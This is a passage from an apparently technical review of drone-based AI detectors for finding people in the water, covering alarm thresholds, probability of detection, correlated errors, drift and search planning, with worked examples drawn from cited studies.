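A false alarm uses up a minute of the search, so it is a mistake to treat it as a minor nuisance. At the higher threshold, each minute of searching gives a 1.8% chance of finding the person (80% divided by 44). Each false alarm therefore loses a 1.8% chance of a rescue, which makes missing a person 55 times as bad as a false alarm and the correct threshold 1/56, or 0.018. The extra alarms each have a one-in-400 chance of being the person, far below that threshold. For the same ten-point gain in recall, lowering the threshold would have been worthwhile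 only if it had added fewer than 2.75 false alarms per square kilometre.

Faster checks would make the lower threshold the better choice. If an operator could dismiss each false alarm in three seconds, a search at the higher threshold would cover the area in about 40 minutes, again with an 80% chance of success. A search at the lower threshold would have an 86% chance in the same time. The advice to use low thresholds is therefore sound when checks are quick and the operator stays attentive. It is also sound once the drone has covered the whole area and has battery left, because checking doubtful detections no longer takes time away from unsearched water.

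Driving research has a similar problem. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, point out that a detector can satisfy a measure of safety alone by raising many false alarms. They therefore pair a recall measure with a precision measure, and both give more weight to objects close to the car or likely to collide with it. When they compared nine detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset, the best detector by the usual ranking was often not the best by theirs. For a search drone, a natural counterpart would be the chance of finding the person before time runs out.

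### Weighting people above objects

"Vulnerable" can mean people as opposed to objects, or the people who are hardest to see, such as children and people who lie motionless, have no life jacket or wear dark clothing. Driving researchers mostly use it in the first sense, for pedestrians and cyclists as opposed to vehicles. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which pedestrians a car most needs to detect, based on how abruptly pedestrians can stop or turn. In simulated accidents, 96% of the pedestrians the method marked as critical were critical, but it marked only 45% of all critical pedestrians.

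A severity-weighted confusion table compares the true class of an object with the class the detector gave it and attaches a penalty to each mistake. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed these penalties for road traffic:

| True class | Detected as pedestrian | Detected as vehicle | Detected as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
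| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

The table shows that overlooking a pedestrian is worse than braking for nothing, but its plus signs only rank the mistakes. A team that counted the signs would treat a missed pedestrian as four times as bad as a false alarm, and the cost rule would then give a threshold of 0.2.

The penalties designed for driving also need rethinking for sea rescue. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle will probably still brake, so this mistake gets a penalty of only two plus signs. In the MOBDrone tests, the best detector often labelled swimmers as birds. This is as bad as missing them if only the label "person" triggers an alarm, but it may do little harm if the operator sees every box. A safer system would base the alarm on the probability of "person", even when another class is more likely. With a threshold of 0.018, the operator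 would then still see a box with a 5% chance of being a person and a 95% chance of being a bird.

Engineers can also build severity into the training. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, changed the penalty that a detector receives during training for giving a pedestrian a low score. The usual penalty, called focal loss, is

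−α(1 − *p*)^γ log *p*

where *p* is the score for the correct class, α is a constant and γ is usually 2. The middle factor reduces the penalty for objects that the detector already recognises well. Lyssenko and colleagues replaced γ with γ − κ, where κ runs from 0 for a pedestrian in no danger to 1 for one in the greatest danger. Two-thirds of κ comes from the shortest time in which the car could hit the pedestrian and one-third from the distance. For a pedestrian scored 0.5 with κ = 1, the factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which doubles the penalty.

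On nuScenes, recall for critical pedestrians rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with one detector and from 0.918 to 0.950 with another, while overall precision hardly changed. The test set had only 159 critical pedestrians, so the first detector found four more people and the second found five more. For critical pedestrians, distance alone worked as well as the combined measure. Lyssenko and colleagues could not say how dangerous the false alarms were and left that for later work.

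A drone has no collision to predict, so a team would have to base κ on something else. A face-down position or a missing life jacket would be obvious candidates, but someone would have to label them in the training images. Giving the whole "person" class a higher weight would not be enough, because it could raise the scores of brightly dressed swimmers without making motionless people much easier to find.

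### Counting the same cost twice

Weighting a class during training changes what its scores mean. If mistakes on people count *w* times as much as mistakes on background, a detector that fits its training data perfectly will turn a true probability *p* into a score of

*wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With tenfold weighting, a true probability of 0.1 becomes 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. The detector is badly overconfident by design.

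Suppose the crew considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.09, for calibrated scores. If the crew applies that threshold to scores that already include the tenfold weight, it will check every box with a true probability above 0.0099. This is the correct threshold for a ratio of 100 to 1, so the crew has counted the weight twice. The crew can get the intended result either with unweighted training and a threshold of 0.09, or with weighted training and a threshold of 0.5.

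According to *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024), one advantage of calibrated scores is that users can decide after training how heavily to weigh each kind of error. This suits a search crew because the harm from a false alarm changes during the flight, and the crew can change a threshold much faster than an engineer can retrain a detector. If an engineer recalibrates a weighted detector on held-out footage, its scores no longer reflect the weighting, so the threshold has to account for the harm from each kind of error instead.

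A change in the mix of people and background has the same effect on scores as a class weight. Elkan proved a rule for choosing the share of negative examples in the training data to match a given cost ratio, but argued that this rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) corrects for a change in the mix by moving the default threshold from 0.5 to *r*/(*r* + *r*′), where *r* is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and *r*′ is the ratio in use.

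For example, suppose a team trains on equal numbers of people and pieces of clutter, but a real search has 100 pieces of clutter for each person. If both errors are equally bad, the score threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.09. A crew that applied the cost rule's 0.001 threshold directly to these scores would check boxes with as little as a one in 100,000 chance of containing a person.

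Gamerdinger and colleagues combined class weights with a tuned threshold without counting the cost twice. They chose the threshold by trying values from 0.01 to 0.99 on the finished scores rather than calculating it from the costs, so the tuning took the weights into account. They tuned it on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. They also tuned it to maximise F1, a combination of precision and recall that has no setting for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

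### "Probably okay" and "probably not okay"

Most people in the water at a busy bathing lake are fine, so a drone has to pick out anyone who is in trouble. In *Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Enhanced Search and Rescue of Drowning Swimmers* (2026), Zell, Schneidereit and colleagues describe the detectors they trained for this task in RescueFly, a German project that stations drones in hangars beside lakes. They filmed 65 volunteers at Lake Partwitz over two days and produced 18,518 labelled images. They labelled people who were swimming, floating or standing "prob. ok" (probably okay), and those who were under water or floating face down "prob. NOT ok".

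These labels describe posture, which is an imperfect guide to who needs help. Someone diving for fun would be labeled "probably not okay". Zell and colleagues note that drowning is often silent and that victims try to keep their heads just above the surface, so from the air they could easily look "probably okay". In a man-overboard search, everyone in the water needs help, so both labels should raise an alarm.

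All six YOLO models in the study reached an AP50 of at least 0.993, but the training and test images came from the same lake and the same two days. The labelling method could also have hidden some misses. Zell and colleagues labelled new images by running a trained model on them, then removing its false detections and correcting its wrong labels. They don't mention adding people the model had overlooked, and if nobody did, the test would not have counted those people as missed.

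In one example scene, the small models scored "prob. ok" swimmers at 0.93 or higher but scored a "prob. NOT ok" person as low as 0.61. The largest models gave that person at least 0.95. Zell and colleagues suspect that the small models had too few training examples of people in distress. They also suggest raising the threshold to remove false alarms caused by reflections and to stop one swimmer from getting both labels. In this scene, a shared threshold of 0.7 would have kept every healthy swimmer but missed the person in trouble, at least with the weakest model. Separate thresholds for the two labels would avoid this.

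All the emergencies in the data were staged, and Zell and colleagues recommend adding children and older people. Other datasets have similar gaps. Zell and colleagues describe a swimming-pool dataset by Hasan and colleagues in which everyone is male and aged 18 to 21.

### A minimum recall for each group

A team can assign the same penalty to every missed person, which avoids ranking lives. But with one threshold for everyone, the detector will still miss hard-to-see people more often. The team can therefore also require a minimum recall for each group, including the people who are hardest to see.

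Two hypothetical detectors produce the same number of false alarms. Detector A finds 97% of people with life jackets and 70% of those without, while Detector B finds 93% and 85%. If 20% of the people in the water have no life jacket, A finds 91.6% of everyone and B finds 91.4%. Requiring a detector to find at least 80% of each group rules out A, although B finds 0.2 fewer people per 100 overall.

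One objection to the minimum is that it lets people die for the sake of a better distribution. In this example, the loss is small and depends on the assumed share of people without life jackets. If that share is 40%, A finds 86.2% of people and B finds 89.8%, so using the minimum finds 3.6 more people per 100. Few teams know who will fall overboard in their area, so the minimum partly protects against a wrong guess. The objection is stronger when the mix is well known and meeting the minimum greatly reduces recall for everyone else.

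A minimum recall for each group is still easier to defend than requiring equal recall across groups. A team could meet an equality rule without helping anyone, by making the detector worse at finding people with life jackets.

A more serious problem with requiring a minimum recall is that checking the extra false alarms takes up search time. Suppose that in the 44-minute search, lowering the threshold raises recall for motionless people from 0.6 to 0.8 and again increases false alarms from 2 to 22 per square kilometre. The drone then covers only 52% of the area, and a motionless person's chance of being found falls from 60% to 42%, so the requirement would harm the people it was meant to protect. It would be better to set a minimum chance of being found within a stated time. A team can also raise that chance without more false alarms by collecting more training images of motionless people.

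Even if all lives are valued equally, some misses do more harm than others because some people can't wait as long for rescue. Suppose a person with a life jacket has a 90% chance of surviving if the drone finds them on the first pass and a 70% chance if it finds them later. For a person without one, the chances are 50% and 5%. A miss on the first pass then loses 0.20 lives on average if the person has a life jacket and 0.45 if they don't, so a crew that knows the person has no life jacket should use a lower detection threshold.

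The same calculation gives little weight to someone who will probably die even if the drone finds them. If their chance of surviving is 5% when found now and 1% later, a miss means an expected loss of only 0.04 lives. Some would accept this, because the time could save someone else. A minimum for each group limits how much a crew can discount such a person. Survival times vary enough between individuals to justify some limit.

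People could also disagree about which groups to use. Age, movement, life jacket and clothing colour give 16 combinations even if each has only two values. A detector could meet the minimum for children and for people in dark clothing but still miss most children in dark clothing. Requiring a minimum for all 16 combinations would rule this out, but the team would need enough test footage of each. For motionless children without life jackets, it could safely film only dummies.

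## From detector scores to the probability that an area is empty

When a drone finishes a flight without a sighting, the search coordinator has to estimate how likely it is that the person is in the area searched but was missed. This requires the probability of detection (POD), the chance that the search would have found the person if they were there. The detector's confidence scores can't provide this estimate, because the detector scores only the boxes it draws around possible people, and a patch of sea without a box has no score.

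The theory behind POD comes from the US Navy, where the mathematician Bernard Koopman and others studied how to hunt submarines during the Second World War. The US Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains Koopman's work to rescue planners. The *International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual*, a standard reference for coordinators, uses the same measures.

The probability of containment (POC) is the chance that the person is in the area. Multiplying POC by the probability of detection (POD) gives the probability of success. If POC is 80% and POD is 90%, the search has a 72% chance of finding the person. The Coast Guard counts a detection only if someone recognises the object as the one they are looking for, so a drone's POD includes the operator. If the detector raises an alarm for 90% of people and the operator accepts 90% of those alarms, POD is 81%.

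### What an empty search shows

Suppose the person has an 80% chance of being in area A and a 20% chance of being in area B, which is the same size. The drone searches A and finds nothing. Either the person is in A and the drone missed them, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − POD), or they are in B, which has a probability of 0.2. The new probability for A is its share of the total:

new POC = POC × (1 − POD)/(1 − POC × POD)

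With a POD of 0.9, this is 0.08/0.28, or 29%. With a POD of 0.5, it is 0.40/0.60, or 67%.

A crew that believes its POD is 0.9 will therefore send the drone to B. If the true POD is 0.5, this is the wrong choice, because a search of B has only a 17% chance of success, while a second search of A would have a 33% chance, provided that it isn't bound to miss what the first search missed. The two areas are equally likely to contain the person at a POD of 0.75, so A is the better choice below that value and B is better above it.

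The error grows with every empty search. After two empty searches of A, a crew that assumes a POD of 0.9 would put the chance that the person is there at 4% and might declare the area clear. If the true POD is 0.5, the chance is still 50%.

The U.S. Coast Guard's guide leaves out the division. In its example, a search with a POD of 75% lowers an area's POC from 60% to 15%. This shortcut ranks areas correctly, because the division would raise every area's POC by the same factor, but the probability that the person is in the searched area is 0.15/0.55, or 27%, rather than 15%.

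If the total probability of success is high but there has been no sighting, the guide also advises planners to ask whether they are looking in the wrong place. A drone crew should also ask whether it overestimated its POD.

A POD applies to only one alarm threshold, so a crew that raises the threshold mid-flight to reduce false alarms has to use a lower POD for the water it searches from then on. Boxes that score below the threshold can also change the map. Suppose test flights show that the highest score in a patch falls between 0.05 and 0.1 for 5% of patches with a person and 1% of patches without one. A score in that range multiplies the odds of a person being there by five. If the odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 200, which may not justify an alarm but does justify searching that patch before its neighbours.

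### Sweep width and search coverage

Search planners calculate POD from the sweep width, which is the width of water that a searcher effectively covers. It equals the area under a curve of the chance of detection against sideways distance from the searcher's track. A detector that found everyone within 45 m on either side of the drone, and nobody further out, would have a sweep width of 90 m. So would a detector that found half the people in a strip 180 m wide, the width that the 24 mm-equivalent camera sees from 120 m.

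Search coverage, *C*, is the sweep width times the track length, divided by the area. At 10 m/s, a drone flies 18 km in half an hour. With a sweep width of 90 m, it sweeps 1.62 km², so *C* is 1.62 for a 1 km² area.

If the drone flies at random, POD follows from search coverage alone. Divide the track into *n* short pieces. Each piece sweeps a fraction *C*/*n* of the area, so it misses the person with a probability of 1 − *C*/*n*. If the pieces lie independently of one another, all of them miss with a probability of (1 − *C*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*C*) as *n* grows. This gives

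POD = 1 − exp(−*C*)

The probability of detection (POD) for the half-hour flight is 0.80. At a search coverage of 1, POD is only 0.63, because a random track crosses some water several times and misses other water.

Evenly spaced parallel tracks do better. The Coast Guard's guide compares detectors that have the same sweep width, *W*, but spread it differently:

| Detector and track | POD at *C* = 0.5 | POD at *C* = 1 | POD at *C* = 2 |
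|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everyone in a strip *W* wide, parallel tracks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finds 50% in a strip 2*W* wide, parallel tracks | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Finds 25% in a strip 4*W* wide, parallel tracks | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Random track | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

A detector that finds half the people in view gains less from orderly flying than a perfect one, and its POD of 0.75 at a search coverage of 1 depends on a strong assumption. At that coverage, the strips overlap so that the drone sees all the water twice, and the guide treats the two looks as independent. If the detector misses the same people both times, POD stays at 0.5. That is lower than the 0.63 for a random track, which the guide gives as the minimum to expect from an organised search.

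Rescue manuals have long used a curve that gives a probability of detection (POD) of 0.79 at a search coverage of 1. The curve comes from a model of how easily an observer in an aircraft sees an object at different distances, and according to the guide, nobody has confirmed this model for any situation. Experiments provide a better basis. Robe, a Coast Guard scientist, ran more than a dozen detection experiments and introduced sweep-width tables based on such experiments into the US search manual. A drone with an AI detector would need its own table for each height, sea state and type of target.

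### Why recall per image is not POD

Recall is measured only on people who are visible in single images, whereas POD also includes people hidden by waves while the drone is overhead. A drone usually photographs the same person many times in one pass, so POD can be much higher than recall. How much higher depends on whether the detector tends to miss the same person in successive images.

A detector might have a recall of 0.5 and process ten frames of each person, with a single box enough to raise an alarm. If its errors are independent between frames, it misses a person in all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, so the probability of detection (POD) is 99.9%. If its errors are identical in every frame, it finds half of the people in all ten frames and never finds the other half, so POD is 50%. Recall is 0.5 in both cases, so a test on single images can't distinguish them.

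Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half of the people are easy to see and the detector boxes them in 95% of frames, while the other half are hard to see and it boxes them in only 5%. Average recall is still 0.5. Over ten frames, the detector finds nearly all of the easy half but only 40% of the hard half, so POD is 70%. Two independent frames would give a higher POD, 75%.

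The chance of detecting a person also depends on the alarm rule. Taipalmaa and colleagues required a box in at least half of the frames. With ten independent frames and a recall of 0.5 per frame, only 62% of people would be detected under that rule.

The detector may miss some people in every frame. If they make up 15% of the people in the water, POD can't exceed 0.85, however often the drone returns. In the example with two areas, the probability that the person is in A couldn't fall below 0.12/0.32, or 38%, as long as nobody searches B. A map that treats every pass as independent would keep lowering that probability towards zero.

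### What makes errors repeat

Frames taken a fraction of a second apart show the same person from almost the same angle. Dark clothing makes that person hard to see in all of these frames, and in frames taken an hour later. Glare depends on the positions of the sun, the water and the camera, so it can hide someone throughout one pass but not when the drone comes back on another heading. Waves that cover a head for a few seconds may spoil every frame of a short pass, but they are unlikely to do so again on a later pass. A person floating face down is a harder case, because they may stay in that position for the whole search.

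A second pass helps most when it changes whatever caused the first miss. In the example with easy and hard people, the first pass finds 70%. If people are hard to see because of their clothing, the same half will be hard to see on the second pass, which raises the total to 82%. If the cause is glare, and flying on a new heading means a new random half is hard to see, two passes find 91%.

The drone can change its heading, fly lower, wait for different light or use a thermal camera instead of a colour one. Flying the same route again straight away changes little except the waves. If the true POD is 0.5 because half of all people are invisible to this detector in this light, a second identical search of area A has no chance of success. The drone should then go to area B, even though the person is twice as likely to be in A. Staying in A makes sense only if the crew can search it differently.

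### What researchers have measured

In *Towards Active Vision with UAVs in Marine Search and Rescue*, Li, Taipalmaa and colleagues measured how well a detector finds people in the water from different heights. They took 458 photographs, mostly from directly overhead, of people swimming and standing in Lake Littoinen, Finland, and used them to retrain a YOLOv3 detector. When any small overlap counted as correct, at least 98.8% of detections with scores above 0.5 were correct at heights below 60 m, compared with 83.3% above 90 m.

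The miss rate depended strongly on the matching rule. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector missed more than half of the people. When a box within 100 pixels of a person counted as a hit, it missed fewer than 10% at every height. The 100-pixel rule becomes more lenient as the drone climbs, because 100 pixels from this camera cover about 0.75 m at a height of 20 m and 4.5 m at 120 m. The rule could therefore hide part of the decline in detection with height.

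These results were measured on single photographs of a calm lake. Li and colleagues split the photographs at random, so images of the same swimmers on the same day could be in both the training and test sets. When Taipalmaa and colleagues later treated this lake as unfamiliar water, performance dropped sharply. A miss rate of 10% per photograph therefore doesn't establish a POD of 0.9 for a search elsewhere.

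Ivić, Lanča and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Supported Maritime Search System*, used a measured recall to update a search map. On 4 June 2025, they put four yellow boards, each half a metre square with a metal pole, into Valun Bay in Croatia. One or two drones searched for them from 75 m. The team had trained a YOLOv8 detector on images collected for the experiment. Its recall for the boards was 0.68 on a test set of about 52 images.

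After each picture, the software multiplied the probability assigned to the pictured area by 1 − 0.68, or 0.32. The drones flew at 8 m/s and took a picture every three seconds, so they moved 24 m between pictures. Each picture covered 95 by 53 m, so every spot appeared in at least two, even if the shorter side lay along the track. Two pictures reduced a spot's probability to 0.32², or 10%, of its earlier value, which corresponds to a POD of 0.9 for a single pass. If the second picture only missed the same people as the first, the true POD was 0.68. In an area that started at 80%, the chance that the target was still there would then be 56% instead of 29%.

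Ivić and colleagues measured recall per image but assumed that errors were independent. The trials could not easily test this assumption, because the boards had no GPS trackers and the team could only estimate where the boards had drifted. The detector processed the pictures after each flight, so the map changed as if every picture had been checked immediately. In the first mission, which lasted about 25 minutes, the system found all four boards several times, although one camera saved only about one picture in ten. In the third mission, with less than six minutes of effective search, it found three of the four. These results show that the parts of the system can work together, but four boards are too few to establish a POD, and a yellow board with a pole is a poor substitute for a swimmer's head.

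Other planners assume the detector's performance instead of measuring it. In *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis looked for the best height for a drone's thermal camera. Flying higher covers more water, which raises POC, but each person fills fewer pixels, which lowers POD. The product of the two, the probability of success, peaks at a single height. For POD, they used Johnson's criteria, a standard rule that relates detection to the number of light-dark line pairs an image can resolve across a target. Under these criteria, the chance of detection is 50% at 0.75 line pairs, or about one and a half pixels, across the target.

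In Marques and colleagues' model, the best height is proportional to the size of the target, which they set at half a metre. If only a 20 cm head is visible, the drone should fly at 40% of the height they recommend. The model also leaves out waves, and it maximises success at a single moment rather than over a whole flight. Flying higher also keeps the same water in view for longer, but this helps only if the detector's errors change between frames.

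The US Coast Guard's recent work on people in the water doesn't provide a POD either, so it can't be used to compare human observers' detection rates with a drone's. *Enhanced Person in the Water Detection* (Connelly, 2020) describes a field test of four devices meant to make a person with a life jacket easier to see. Nineteen observers on boats and in an aircraft rated how noticeable the devices were from 1 to 10, but the report omits the individual results to protect the inventors. The pilots noticed that a moving light on a partly submerged object could draw their attention and then disappear before they could confirm its position. An object that appears and disappears gives a detector several different chances to find it, but repeated views of an object that stays dark and still may be too similar to count as separate chances.

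POD can be measured directly by hiding people and counting how many the searchers find. *Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind on land in Norway. Six helicopter crews and six drone teams flew 48 searches over three areas without knowing how many volunteers were hidden there. On average, they found more than 83% of the volunteers, but in dense forest the helicopters found 71% and the drones 73%. These figures include the effects of repeated errors, gaps in the flight path and operator mistakes, which recall per image leaves out. They are of little use for estimating POD in AI-assisted searches at sea, because the volunteers stayed still on land and only one drone team had help from AI, but the same method would work with dummies in the water.

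### How drift changes the map

A person in the water moves with the current and the wind, so the probabilities on a search map have to move too. Ivić and colleagues released 12 floating buoys that reported their positions every 10 seconds, and fitted a model of the current to the positions of some of them. On their map, the modelled current carries the probability along, uncertainty about the current spreads it out, and each photograph lowers it in the water in view.

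To set the rate of spreading, they compare where the model expected the buoys to be after ten minutes with where they actually were. If *S* is the average error and *T* the time between updates, the rate is

*D* = *S*²/(4*T*)

An error of 30 m after 600 seconds gives a diffusion coefficient of 0.375 m² per second. In this diffusion model, errors in different ten-minute periods partly cancel out, so the typical error after an hour is √6 × 30 m, or 73 m. If the drift model always underestimates the current in the same direction, the errors add up to 180 m, and the person could drift outside the area that the map considers likely. The map, like the one for detection, is then unreliable because it assumes that errors don't repeat. A person may also drift differently from a buoy because the wind pushes them by a different amount or in a different direction.

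Marques and colleagues simulated the drift paths of 10,000 virtual people from a reported position with an error of 800 m, using winds and currents that were strong for the Mediterranean. After 20 minutes, the search area had grown to 1.2 by 1.2 km. Such growth quickly lowers POD. If drift doubles the area from 1 to 2 km², the search coverage of the half-hour flight falls from 1.62 to 0.81, and the POD for a random track falls from 0.80 to 0.56.

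Drift also moves water that the drone has already searched. In a current of 0.5 m/s, a cleared patch is 300 m away after ten minutes. A coordinator who marks it on a fixed chart would send the drone back over the same water and skip the water that has replaced it. A person from nearby water could also have drifted into the cleared patch, so the spreading term lets some probability flow back in.

Even during a single flight, drift can open gaps between the strips of water the drone sees. Suppose the drone flies legs 1 km long at 10 m/s, 90 m apart, and sees a strip 90 m wide. Each leg takes 100 seconds, in which a current of 0.5 m/s carries a person 50 m. If the person drifts opposite to the direction in which the drone moves from one leg to the next, the tracks are 140 m apart relative to the water, and the drone misses more than a third of it. If they drift in the same direction, the strips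 overlap, and the pattern covers only 44% of the intended water. In its guide, the U.S. Coast Guard warns that such patterns can do worse than a random search and recommends planning them relative to the person's expected movement instead of the seabed.

Anchors don't always keep test targets in place. In Connelly's trial, strong wind and current dragged the anchored targets about half a nautical mile. A team that measures POD with dummies should therefore track the dummies' positions rather than rely on the charted ones.

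### When the drone's own position is uncertain

The map also has to allow for errors in the drone's estimated position. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance*, simulated drones that search without satellite navigation and estimate their positions by measuring distances to one another. Their software draws a circle around each drone's estimated position, large enough that it nearly always contains the true position. It marks a spot as searched only if the camera would have covered that spot from every point in the circle.

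For a camera that looks straight down at a strip 90 m wide, a circle with a radius of 10 m leaves only the middle 70 m marked as searched, so the drone has to fly its tracks closer together. In the main simulation, the positions of the 14 drones were known to within about 0.45 m, so the rule had little effect on their search. The simulation also assumed that a drone detects everything in its field of view. In practice, a spot marked as searched has definitely been in view, but a person there may still have been missed.

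The Coast Guard's guide accounts for position error by averaging the detection curve over the drone's possible positions. This makes the curve lower and wider, but the area under it, and therefore the sweep width, stays the same. The probability of detection (POD) for parallel tracks falls because the tracks overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. As the error grows, POD approaches the value for a random track. At a search coverage of 1, even a perfect detector's POD could then fall from 1 to about 0.63.

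An error in the camera angle can also make a drone mark the wrong water as searched, even if its GPS position is perfect. From 120 m, a 5° error shifts the centre of the picture by about 10 m.

### When the map starts out wrong

A correct POD doesn't make up for a poor starting map. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes the chance of success calculated from the planner's map from the chance given where the person really is. Suppose the map again gives area A 80% and area B 20%, the areas are the same size, and the drone has enough flying time for their coverages to add up to 3. The best plan on that map gives A a coverage of 2.19 and B 0.81. POD is then 0.89 in A and 0.55 in B, and the planner's overall chance of success is 82%. If the person is in B, the true chance is 55%, and splitting the time equally would have raised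 it to 78%.

Hong argues that no search plan can be best wherever the person is, so the planner can't avoid this by finding one. Hong also proves that both probabilities approach 100% as the search goes on, but the proof assumes unlimited time and a known chance of detection that keeps rising with effort. A person in cold water doesn't have unlimited time, and the assumption about detection fails if the detector never draws a box on some people.

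## Acting on an uncertain detection

When a detector draws a box around a possible person, the crew can ignore it, have an operator check the image, bring the drone down for a second look, send a boat or drop a float. These responses need different confidence thresholds, because an unnecessary second look wastes half a minute, while an unnecessary drop can use up the only float on board.

### What each wrong choice costs

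If the crew ignores a real person, they also mark that patch of water as searched on the map that guides the drone, so the drone avoids it. Asking an operator takes no flying time if the drone continues along its route, but the operator has to divide their attention among more pictures. A second look leaves less time for the rest of the search, and a boat sent to check what turns out to be a buoy has to leave its own search area. A float dropped beside a buoy is wasted, and if it carries a GPS transmitter, like the Danish team's, it may lead the rescue boat to the wrong place.

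The drone can also hurt the person it has found. Ignoring air resistance, a 1 kg float dropped from 10 m hits the water at 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Dropped from 2 m, it hits at about 6 m/s, with a fifth of the energy. The Danish prototype weighs 24.8 kg, so it could kill a swimmer if its motors failed directly above them. In normal flight, its rotors push air down with a force equal to that weight, which may blow spray into the face of someone struggling to breathe.

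A drone could avoid some of this by staying to one side and dropping the float slightly upwind, so that it drifts towards the person. The float still has to land close, because someone who has lost the use of their hands in cold water may be unable to reach it or hold on. A fast approach may also cause a swimmer to panic and waste strength trying to get away. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) reports that people were more likely to run from a drone the faster it approached.

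The table below uses invented losses, measured in percentage points of the person's chance of survival. If nobody is at the detected location, the loss comes from using time and equipment that the crew could have used to find the person elsewhere. The last column gives the probabilities that a person is there for which each response has the lowest expected loss.

| Response | Loss if nobody is there | Loss if a person is there | Best when the probability is |
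|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the box | 0 | 60 | below 0.004 |
| Send the picture to an operator and fly on | 0.2 | 12 | 0.004 to 0.10 |
| Fly lower and look again | 1 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Look again and send a boat at the same time | 3 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| Drop a float at once | 20 | 1 | above 0.89 |

If a detection box has a 30% chance of containing a person, ignoring it loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 points on average. Dropping a float immediately loses 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3 points, and taking a second look loses 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

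These ranges depend on the circumstances. If the person has no life jacket and loses another ten points with every response that delays the float, an immediate drop becomes the best choice above 0.59 instead of 0.89. With a second float on board, wasting one might subtract 5 points instead of 20, which lowers the original threshold to 0.50. A higher risk of injury has the opposite effect. If an immediate drop subtracted 4 points instead of 1 because the float might hit the person, the drone should look again first even if someone is certain to be there.

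### A planner that goes back for a better view

A second look is worth the time only if it could change what the crew does next. Sandino, Caccetta and colleagues (*Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data*, 2022) built a planner that makes this kind of choice on board a drone weighing under 2 kg. It models the search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. The planner keeps a probability distribution, called the belief, over the possible situations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

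Each possible state includes the drone's position, whether it has crashed or left the permitted area, whether it has detected a possible victim, and the victim's position and the confidence of the detection. Every four seconds the drone can move forward, backward, left, right, up or down, or hover. It then receives an observation containing its estimated position, any obstacle ahead, and the location and confidence of any detection. The planner updates its belief about the state and chooses the next action.

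Confidence here is the share of recent frames in which the detector reported a person. If 17 of 20 frames have a detection, the confidence is 85%, which is the planner's threshold for confirming a victim. The threshold filters out brief errors, but an object that looks like a person in every frame would still pass it.

The rewards determine how the drone behaves:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Crash | −50 |
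| Leaving the permitted area | −25 |
| Possible victim in view | +25, plus up to 25 more for flying low |
| Victim confirmed while descending | a further +50 |
| Step without a detection | −2.5, plus a penalty of up to 25 for flying low |
| Photographing the same ground again | up to −5 |

The drone therefore searches from high up and descends once it detects something. Rewards shrink by 5% with every step, so a confirmation that comes one minute later counts for less than half as much. The rewards don't account for the danger the drone poses to the victim, so a team using it at sea would need to add a penalty for hovering directly over a swimmer.

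Sandino and colleagues tested the planner on land in Queensland, Australia, with a mannequin in a strip 6 m wide and 60 m long. The mannequin lay either in the open or partly hidden by a tree. They compared a fixed back-and-forth route with the planner in control throughout, and with a hybrid that followed the fixed route until the first detection and then let the planner investigate:

| Flight mode | Found in the open | Found by the tree | Flights with a false location | Average time, open / tree |
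|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 170 s overall |
| Planner throughout | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 12 | 146 s / 148 s |
| Hybrid | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 12 | 392 s / 289 s |

Over both locations, the fixed route found the mannequin in 8 of 10 flights, the planner in 8 of 12 and the hybrid in 9 of 12. The samples are too small to rank the three, but they don't show that looking again found the mannequin more often overall. The planner did better by the tree, where a new viewpoint can help, and worse in the open. The hybrid, which is closest to what a search drone would do, took two to four minutes longer than the fixed route, a delay that someone in cold water without a life jacket may not survive.

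Some of the problems came from the detector, which Sandino and colleagues had not trained on aerial images and which shrank every frame to 300 by 300 pixels. It misclassified a parked car as a person, and strong wind caused most of the misses by shaking the camera. In one flight the planner worked as intended, moving the drone from 16 m, where the tree was in the way, to a clearer view at 10 m. The detector's confidence rose from 19.5% to 90%.

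The thermal camera flew only in preliminary tests, at dawn in temperatures of 7 to 14 °C, with a detector trained on 5,175 thermal images of adults. In the example flight, confidence rose from 31.75% to 83.33% as the drone came closer, just short of the 85% threshold used with the colour camera. The drone carried only one camera at a time, so the tests don't show whether switching from colour to thermal would settle a doubtful detection. The planner also assumes a single victim who stays still, but people in the water can drift.

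### Rejecting doubtful detections

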